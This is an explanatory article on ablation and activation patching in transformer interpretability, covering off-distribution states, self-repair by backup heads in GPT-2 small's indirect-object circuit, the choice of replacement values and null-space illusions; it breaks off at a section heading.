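# Off-distribution states and self-repair when parts of a neural network are ablated or patched

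## What does a researcher do when ablating or patching part of a network?

Researchers use ablation and activation patching to find out what the parts of a trained neural network do. They run the network on an input, replace the output of one part partway through the run, and measure how much the network's final output changes. In ablation, the replacement value carries no information about the current input. In activation patching, it is the value that the same part produced on a different, deliberately chosen input. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Biologists use similar methods when they study animals with a damaged brain area or a disabled gene.

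In many of these experiments, researchers infer that a part does little because removing it changed little. This inference can be wrong because the replacement value may put the network in an internal state that no ordinary input produces, or because later parts of the network may respond to the change in a way that hides the loss.

### Components and the residual stream

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately using many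 simple units called neurons.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this machinery as a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its own output back in. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. If z(l) stands for the residual stream after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) for what that layer's attention heads and MLP add, then

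z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

A component is anything that adds its own vector to this sum, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron. Researchers also treat a single direction in activation space as a component when they can replace the activity along it separately. The additive structure makes the experiments easy to run because a researcher can replace one term of the sum and let the network compute the others.

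After the last layer, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size σ. In the common variant RMSNorm, σ is the square root of the average squared entry; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the components, provided that σ stays fixed. However, an ablation can change σ.

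Researchers usually track a behaviour with the logit difference, which is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to probability because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both tokens' scores equally. However, it can improve when a patch merely breaks the model and so lowers the score of a confident wrong answer.

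### A running example: who gets the drink?

Much of the work on self-repair starts from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

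Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that one name has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. These heads are labelled 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the layer number first and the head number second, both counted from zero.

In a separate test for copying, the researchers took the vector for a name, passed it through a head's output weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

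### Three ways to ablate

A component of a network produces an output A(x) on input x. To ablate the component, a researcher replaces A(x) with some other value and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, formally define the usual replacements, all of which are statistically independent of x.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | What a name-mover head then adds to the residual stream |
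|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X)], the average over many inputs X | Its average output, which may still indicate "a name" but no particular one |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), the output on another input x′ | Whatever it wrote for, say, a sentence about Alice and Bob |

In *The Hittite problem*, Arora compares the researcher to a spy who can tamper with a foreign government's encrypted messages but cannot read them. The spy changes a message and watches what the government does next. Zero ablation erases the message, mean ablation replaces it with a dull, typical one, and resample ablation replaces it with a random one from the archive.

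Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average rather than with zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant background, and zero ablation gave them noisy results in practice. They computed the averages over sentences with three unrelated names ("Mary and John … Alice") rather than over the IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would have kept the information that a name repeats, which is part of what the network needs to solve the task.

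The result of resample ablation depends on which x′ the researcher draws. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and still saw large differences between draws.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces the random x′ with a chosen one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it to non-experts with a pair of prompts and three runs:

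1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. A researcher then repeats the third run for other layers, positions or heads.

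The choice of prompt pair determines which components the experiment can detect. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them will miss any component that handles English, or landmarks in general. In the IOI task, changing only the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the correct answer, so patching picks out the components that track who receives the drink. Replacing every name picks out a broader set of components.

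Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest *clean* and its altered version *corrupted*. In noising, they copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. In denoising, they copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it. Resample ablation is noising in which the corrupted prompt is drawn at random.

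Noising and denoising are different experiments, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small logic circuit. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both send it the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals that both matter. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, denoising either component restores the answer, but noising A alone has no visible effect because B still sends the right signal. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, each relative to the chosen pair of prompts.

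Denoising can also miss components that the network relies on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, but only because its saved value already reflects the head's output, so a denoising sweep would identify the neuron and miss the head.

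Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe noising as the current default for measuring importance in transformers. They also prove that noising and denoising estimate different quantities, which differ by how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. This default is awkward for studying self-repair because a component and its backup form an either-or circuit, and noising them one at a time detects neither.

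### Direct, indirect and total effect

Ablating a component can change the output in two ways. The component's contribution to the logits disappears, and later components, which take their input from the altered residual stream, may change their contributions. McGrath and colleagues separate these effects with notation from causal inference, in which do(A = a) means "set A to a, whatever it would otherwise have been". Let Y(x) be the logit difference on input x, and let M be all the later components.

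- **Total effect:** Y(x | do(A = a)) − Y(x). The later components respond freely.
- **Direct effect:** Y(x | do(A = a, M = M(x))) − Y(x). The researcher holds the later components at the values they had in the intact run.
- **Indirect effect:** the reverse arrangement. A keeps its original value, and the later components take the values they would have had after the ablation.

For example, in a network of three components, A comes first, B takes input from A, and C does not. We ignore the final normalisation, so that contributions to the logit difference add, and assume that ablating A brings its contribution to zero.

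| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | |
| Ablate A, hold B and C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Ablate A, where B relies on A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −2.8 |
| Ablate A, where B compensates | 0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is −2.0 in both versions of the network. If B relies on A, the indirect effect is −0.8 and the total effect is −2.8. If B compensates, the indirect effect is +1.4, and a researcher who looks only at the output sees a drop of 0.6. The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total in this toy network, but they may not in a real one because of normalisation and other non-linear steps.

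Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit after ablation minus the change in the component's direct effect. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the last row of the table, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

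To measure a total effect, a researcher runs the ablated network. Measuring a direct effect takes less computation. The researcher takes the vector that the component wrote at the last token position, divides it by the σ of the intact run, and multiplies it by the unembedding weights for the relevant tokens. Only components at the last position have a direct effect, since information from other positions must first pass through an attention head. Wang and colleagues used a somewhat looser method, path patching, which lets a head's replaced output reach the logits by any route that avoids other attention heads. Because MLP layers could still respond to the replaced output, the "direct" effects they measured include some of what the stricter definition counts as indirect.

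Papers use different terms for the effect of noising a component, which can mislead readers. Causal mediation analysis, the statistical framework behind patching, treats the network's *input* as the cause and the component as a go-between. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore call the result of noising a component its "natural indirect effect", meaning the part of the input's influence that travels through the component. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, the same number is the component's total effect with the sign reversed.

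### "It changed little, so it does little"

An ordinary ablation experiment measures a component's total effect, and it is natural to treat the size of that effect as the component's importance. McGrath and colleagues started with that expectation and, if anything, expected total effects to exceed direct ones, because an ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also break later components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, list circuit discovery, attribution and the evaluation of unlearning (attempts to remove knowledge from a model) among the practices that infer a component's contribution from ablations.

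The usual risk of an off-distribution state is that it makes a component look more important than it is. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" later components, by making the network treat the input as a different one or by giving it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The output then gets worse for reasons that have little to do with what the component contributes.

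Off-distribution states can also make a component appear to have a role it doesn't have. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed cases in which an unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, and the network produces the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicted. It is harder to establish how often this misleads people in practice. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different patching methods could lead to different interpretability results, but they only suspected, on tentative evidence, that this was linked to off-distribution behaviour.

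Self-repair, by contrast, makes a component look less important than it is. The standard example is the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because backup heads take over their work. Someone who saw only that figure could reasonably conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

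Both errors can occur in one experiment. Suppose B compensates as in the table, but the replacement value also disturbs C, which A does not ordinarily affect, so that C's contribution falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The logit difference then drops by 1.6, which is fairly close to A's direct effect of 2.0, so the measurement looks reliable.

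## Do zero, mean and resample ablation create states the network never meets?

Usually they do. Zero and mean ablation often give a component an output that it never produces on a real input. Resample ablation gives it a real output from a different input, which tends to conflict with what the rest of the network has computed. In some experiments this matters little and all three methods identify the same components, but in others the choice of replacement value changes a measured effect several-fold or reverses the conclusion.

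### One component: activations on a circle

Suppose a component outputs only two numbers, and over all ordinary inputs these pairs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0).

| Replacement | Value | Distance to the nearest real activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Mean | (3, 0) | 1 |
| Resample | Any point on the circle, such as (3, 1) | 0 |

Zero is far away because nothing in training forces a component's outputs to lie around zero. The mean falls in the empty middle of the circle, since an average of many real outputs need not resemble any of them. If the activations filled the whole disc instead of its rim, the mean would be an ordinary value, but zero would still be 2 away. How unnatural a replacement is therefore depends on how the real activations are distributed, which is hard to establish in hundreds of dimensions.

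Automatic checks for off-distribution values can miss them. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which are networks that score other models' answers. The library fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each component's ordinary activations and flags any patched value whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which is measured in units of the natural spread, exceeds 2. On the circle, every real activation is about 1.4 from the mean by this measure and zero is about 4.2 from it, so the check correctly flags zero. But the mean itself has a distance of 0, so the check rates it as the most typical value even though no real activation is near it.

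A threshold of 2 is also too low in higher dimensions, because a typical real activation with d dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about √d. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, which has 64 dimensions, that distance is about 8, so the threshold would flag nearly every real activation.

### Two components that always agree

A resampled value lies on the circle, but later components read it together with many other outputs, and individually ordinary values can form a combination that no input produces.

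Suppose components A and B both signal which name a sentence repeats, with +1 for John and −1 for Mary. Real inputs produce only (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). If the two names are equally common and a researcher resamples A alone, half of the draws produce a mismatch such as (−1, +1). A later neuron that adds the two signals then receives 0, a value it never received in training.

Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to a single component creates a combination of values with almost no chance of occurring naturally, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine any one neuron's value almost exactly.

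Resampling A and B together from the same other input makes them consistent with each other again. They are then inconsistent with every other component that carries information about the original sentence. Replacing those components too eventually makes the state fully natural, but by that point the network is just running on the other input.

Statisticians who study the importance of a model's inputs partly avoid unnatural inputs by replacing a pixel, for example, with a value drawn to fit the surrounding pixels rather than one from a random image. This method doesn't transfer well to the inside of a network. If the other components nearly determine the ablated component's value, a draw that fits them nearly reproduces the original value, so the ablation removes almost nothing. When a network holds the same information in several places, it is hard to see how anyone could delete one copy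 and keep the overall state natural.

### The causal scrubbing argument

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. If the explanation is that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour, the researcher replaces the component's output with its output on a random input, which should do equally well. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons for preferring this kind of resampling to zero and mean ablation.

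One is the geometric problem above: neither zero nor the mean needs to be a plausible activation.

They also argued that replacing a module's output with a constant can worsen or improve performance for reasons unrelated to the module's role. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions are larger whenever one module outputs its mean value. Training never corrected this quirk because the module never outputs exactly its mean on real inputs. If the module is irrelevant to the data under study, mean ablation will still worsen performance when the model's predictions on those data are too high, making the module look useful, and improve performance when they are too low, making it look harmful. Replacing the output with random real values avoids this particular error.

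Their remaining objection is that replacing a component's output with a constant removes all its variation, which the network may depend on. They imagine a network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, the network uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 therefore changes almost nothing, and a researcher may conclude that M2 is irrelevant. Resample ablation of M2 lowers performance much more.

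In this example, zero occurred throughout training and the network learned a response to it, so it is not an off-distribution state. Zero ablation is still a poor guide to what M2 does in the intact network, so keeping a network in familiar states isn't enough to reveal a component's role. Chan and colleagues conceded that dropout makes zero ablation slightly more reasonable, but added that it is rarely clear how a model handles dropout internally.

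Li and Janson are more favourable to zero ablation in networks trained with dropout. Such a network has learned to treat zero as "no information", so the drop in performance reflects only the missing information. However, dropout also increases redundancy, with more components sharing each computation, which makes the computation harder to locate. Retraining an existing network with dropout produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

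Chan and colleagues wanted to test whether M2 is irrelevant, and the large drop from resampling it shows that it is not. Changing an irrelevant component's output should do no harm, whatever the new value is. By Li and Janson's reasoning, though, some of the drop comes from the false signal in M2's resampled output, so the drop is a poor measure of how much M2 contributes.

Causal scrubbing can also create combinations of activations that the network never produces. If an explanation treats four activations as unimportant, a researcher can take all four from one other input or draw each from a different one. Chan and colleagues consider both reasonable, but independent draws test a more specific hypothesis because they allow more swaps. Chan and colleagues chose not to draw every activation separately by default, partly to preserve some of the usual correlations between the values that reach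 each part of the network, though they were not sure which correlations mattered.

### Replacing part of a vector

Researchers often replace only part of a layer's activation, such as the value of one neuron. Grant and colleagues proved that this can produce an unnatural vector even when every value in it comes from a real input.

If a network's real activations all lie within a filled disc of radius 1 around (3, 0), two of them could be (4, 0) and (3, 1), both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (4, 0) with the second coordinate of (3, 1) gives (4, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre.

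The general theorem is that a set of activations survives every such patch only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. The proof builds an arbitrary combination one coordinate at a time:

1. Start with a real activation that has the desired first value.
2. Patch in the second value from a real activation that has it, then the third, and so on.
3. If no patch ever leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to the set too.

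Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes. The same proof works if each "coordinate" is the whole output of a component, so it applies to A and B above, whose real states include (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) but not (−1, +1).

The theorem guarantees that at least one patch leaves the set, but not that most do. If activations fill the disc evenly, only about 9% of random patches land outside it. If activations lie only on the rim, nearly all random patches land off the rim.

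Grant and colleagues therefore also measured divergence in real language models, using three common methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, in 100 contexts.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are separate networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features and then reconstruct it. They compared 2,000 reconstructions with the originals, from one layer of the same model.
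- **Distributed alignment search** learns new axes for the activation space, so that some of them carry a hypothesised variable, and swaps the values along those axes between inputs. They compared 1,000 of the resulting vectors with natural ones.

The main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least average distance that points in one cloud must travel to form another. By this measure, all three methods produced activations that were farther from natural activations than natural activations were from each other. With the autoencoder, reconstruction alone moved the activations, even though no feature had been removed or changed.

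Grant and colleagues stress that divergence doesn't make the methods invalid, since some of it is harmless. They found that unnatural states are common across interventions, but did not measure how far zero, mean or resample ablation of whole components takes a network from its usual states.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a different goal. Instead of looking for a natural replacement, they look for the constant that does the least damage. If M(x) is the intact network's prediction on input x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when component A outputs a, the optimal constant is

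a\* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

The loss L is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated network's predicted probabilities are from the intact network's. The average is over inputs from the task. No formula gives a\*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean. On the circle, a\* could lie anywhere in the plane, including far from any real activation.

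The method is based on a distinction between deleting information and spoofing later components. Suppose a network must choose between two labels and relies entirely on component A. With no information from A, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. If A instead outputs its value for the other label, the network is certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. The network reaches this second state naturally on the other input, but the loss greatly overstates the effect of losing A's information.

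Optimal ablation removes all the information in A about the current input, because a constant can't carry any. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove it too. None of them can have a lower average loss than a\*, because each uses either another constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss can't be lower than the loss of its best member. Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond that of a\* comes entirely from spoofing.

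They compared the methods on the IOI task, ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. They also included counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with random, distinct names.

| Method | Mean loss from ablating one component | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
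|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 67% of the loss under mean ablation is avoidable, compared with at least 82% under resampling and 89% under zero ablation. Resampling does worse than mean ablation here, even though it is the only one of the three that uses real activations, apparently because inserting a specific wrong name does more damage than inserting an average.

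Counterfactual ablation comes close to optimal ablation for the median component, because the edited sentence shares most of its words with the original and the replacement conflicts with less of the network's state. Its mean loss is still more than eight times higher than optimal ablation's, which suggests that the two methods give very different results for a few components with large effects. Counterfactual ablation also needs a suitable edited sentence for every input, and some tasks don't have an obvious one.

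Li and Janson acknowledge two weaknesses of optimal ablation. If a component always sends a strong, specific signal, there may be no neutral value to replace it with, in which case some spoofing remains. The method may also activate mechanisms that the intact network doesn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste capacity.

That reassurance is weak for the IOI task, where GPT-2 small has backup heads. The constant is chosen to minimise the loss, so it will tend to be the value that best lets the backup heads take over. Optimal ablation therefore reduces overestimates of a component's importance but may worsen underestimates. It measures how well the network could perform without a component's information, which can be quite different from how much the intact network uses that information.

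### How much the choice changes conclusions

The replacement value matters particularly when researchers test a circuit, a set of components and connections thought to perform a task. They usually keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and call the circuit faithful if most of the logit difference remains. Wang and colleagues found that 87% remained for their IOI circuit when they used mean ablation.

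Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test with small changes. The score fell when they resampled instead of averaging, and also when they ablated the other components at every token position rather than only at the positions the circuit left out. When they ablated individual connections between components rather than whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favoured the correct name more strongly than the full network did. That version is arguably the fairest test, since Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in terms of connections.

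Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire network removed all information about the right athlete and left accuracy at about 33%, the rate expected from random guessing. Resampling removed the same information but left accuracy at 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and steered the network to a wrong answer.

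The choice of ablation can matter more when keeping a circuit than when removing it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the components behind individual predictions in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing them changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero ablation, 74% with mean ablation and 75% with resampling. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. Zero ablation does better in the second test for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Most of what this model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing the rest of the network removes that effect.

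Zero and mean ablation can identify different heads as important. In a small 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a researcher looked for the attention head that drives a sparse-autoencoder feature for repeated words. Zero-ablating head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, far more than for any other head reported. Mean-ablating it raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% increase from head 2, which had shown almost no effect under zero ablation. Because this change was an increase, mean ablation identified no head that the feature clearly depended on.

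Mean ablation may have hidden a real effect of head 3 on the feature, so the zero-ablation result was not necessarily an artefact. The researcher computed the mean over test sequences that all repeat a token, so the average may itself have contained the signal for repetition. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the IOI task by averaging over sentences without repeated names. The head 3 experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it can't settle whether the zero-ablation result was an artefact.

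*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during reasoning training, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In one test, mean-ablating a set of "reasoning" heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, as did mean-ablating a set of heads from the base model, so the method barely distinguished the two sets.

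Some results depend less on the replacement value. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked as the most important of 24 groups of components for recalling facts, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another input. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), zero-ablating the neurons linked to one kind of task in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy on that kind of task by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but by less than 1 point on others. An unnatural state that broke the model would probably have damaged performance on the other tasks as well. Large, specific effects like these are less likely to depend on the replacement value than small effects or exact percentages are.

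### Is there a correct replacement value?

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct answer about which parts of a network a task needs, because the ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so they did not need to reverse-engineer it. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection appear essential.

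Earlier researchers graded three automatic circuit-finding methods that relied on resample ablation against the circuit required under zero ablation. None of the methods fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues graded the methods against the circuit required under resample ablation instead, and had all three ablate individual connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same applies to IOI. A researcher should use zero ablation to include the machinery that makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation over similar sentences to study only how the network picks the right name.

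| Replacement | Question it can answer | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the behaviour need anything from this component, including its constant background? | Zero may be far from any real output |
| Mean | Does it need what varies across the reference inputs? | The average may resemble no real output, and keeps whatever the inputs share |
| Resample | Does it matter which input the component's output comes from? | The replacement sends a specific false signal |
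| Counterfactual | Does it need the information that differs between a prompt and its edited version? | The replacement still conflicts with the rest of the network on that information |
| Optimal | How well could the network do without the component's information? | The constant may favour mechanisms that are normally idle |

Whether mean ablation creates states the network never meets depends on the reference inputs used to compute the mean. An average over IOI sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, while an average over general web text mostly removes it and behaves more like zero ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the reference inputs, the replacement value or the metric.

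This argument doesn't make every ablation equally good, however. Two researchers may get different results because they are asking different questions, or because they are asking the same question and one is using a worse method. If both want to know how much a component's information matters, Li and Janson's results give them a reason to distrust zero ablation and resampling, because most of the effect these methods measure is avoidable damage. A researcher who chooses zero ablation to include a component's constant background still can't tell from the size of the effect alone whether the network needed that background or malfunctioned because the value was unfamiliar.

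## When does an off-distribution state lead to a wrong conclusion?

An off-distribution state leads to a wrong conclusion when it changes the output through a computation that ordinary inputs don't use, and the researcher takes the result as evidence of how the network ordinarily works. Most interventions produce off-distribution states, so the presence of one is not enough reason to reject a result. Grant and colleagues call divergence from ordinary states harmless if it doesn't undermine the researcher's claim and pernicious if it does. The two are hard to tell apart because both can produce exactly the output the researcher expected.

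### Harmless and harmful divergence

The simplest harmless divergence is a change that the next step cancels out. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, however large v is. These vectors form the null-space of W, which can be very large. In each MLP layer of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

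Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation ψ, such as all the remaining layers of the network. The behavioural null-space of ψ over a set X of activations is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

Changes within this set are harmless to claims about ψ as a whole, but they can mislead someone studying the individual steps inside ψ, because those steps may change in ways that cancel out by the end.

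Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, which is a neuron, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. It sums the outputs of three units, each of which is zero unless the unit's input is positive, and classifies the input as class A if the total is above zero. Mean-difference patching then adds a vector that should turn two class B activations into class A ones.

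| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Ordinary A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Ordinary B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

In both cases the patch changes the answer to A, and the totals are the same as those of ordinary A inputs. In case 2 the answer comes from unit 1, which the network also uses to identify some ordinary A inputs. In case 1 it comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. If the researcher moves the case 1 activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations, unit 3 switches off and the network no longer answers A.

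Both cases support the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but case 1 is no evidence that the network uses this direction to distinguish A from B.

A hidden pathway can also have effects that researchers don't test for. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also contributes to a third answer, C, together with a signal from the surrounding context. When that signal is 0.8, no ordinary input in the example produces C, but the patched case 1 input does. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would see the expected A every time. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context.

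### A patch that combines two useless directions

A null-space direction is harmless if a researcher changes it alone, but it can do damage as part of a larger patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are a component's activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

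h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

For this to change the output, the activity along v must differ between the prompts, and later components must depend on it. A direction that the network really uses for the task has both properties. Makelov and colleagues showed that a researcher can also get both by adding two directions that each have only one:

- A *disconnected* direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later depends on it.
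- A *dormant* direction could affect the output, but has the same value on both prompts.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does nothing. In a patch along their sum, the difference between the prompts comes from the disconnected direction, but the patch also adds that difference along the dormant direction.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the sum of the first two directions. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would have produced the same output, but here the third value hasn't changed.

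Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use that signal. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying that signal in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream after layer 8, through which the signal must pass.

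| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer 8 MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

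The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in both comparisons. (No residual stream direction is disconnected from all later components, so for this test the "null-space" contains directions that don't affect where the name movers attend.)

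Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect. A random layer has not learned to represent the order of names, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the trained layer has. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components, because the signal in the residual stream also affects the neurons of every MLP it passes.

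In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and these also stopped working without their null-space part. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that, in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also depends on the null-space. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

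### The dispute over the word "illusion"

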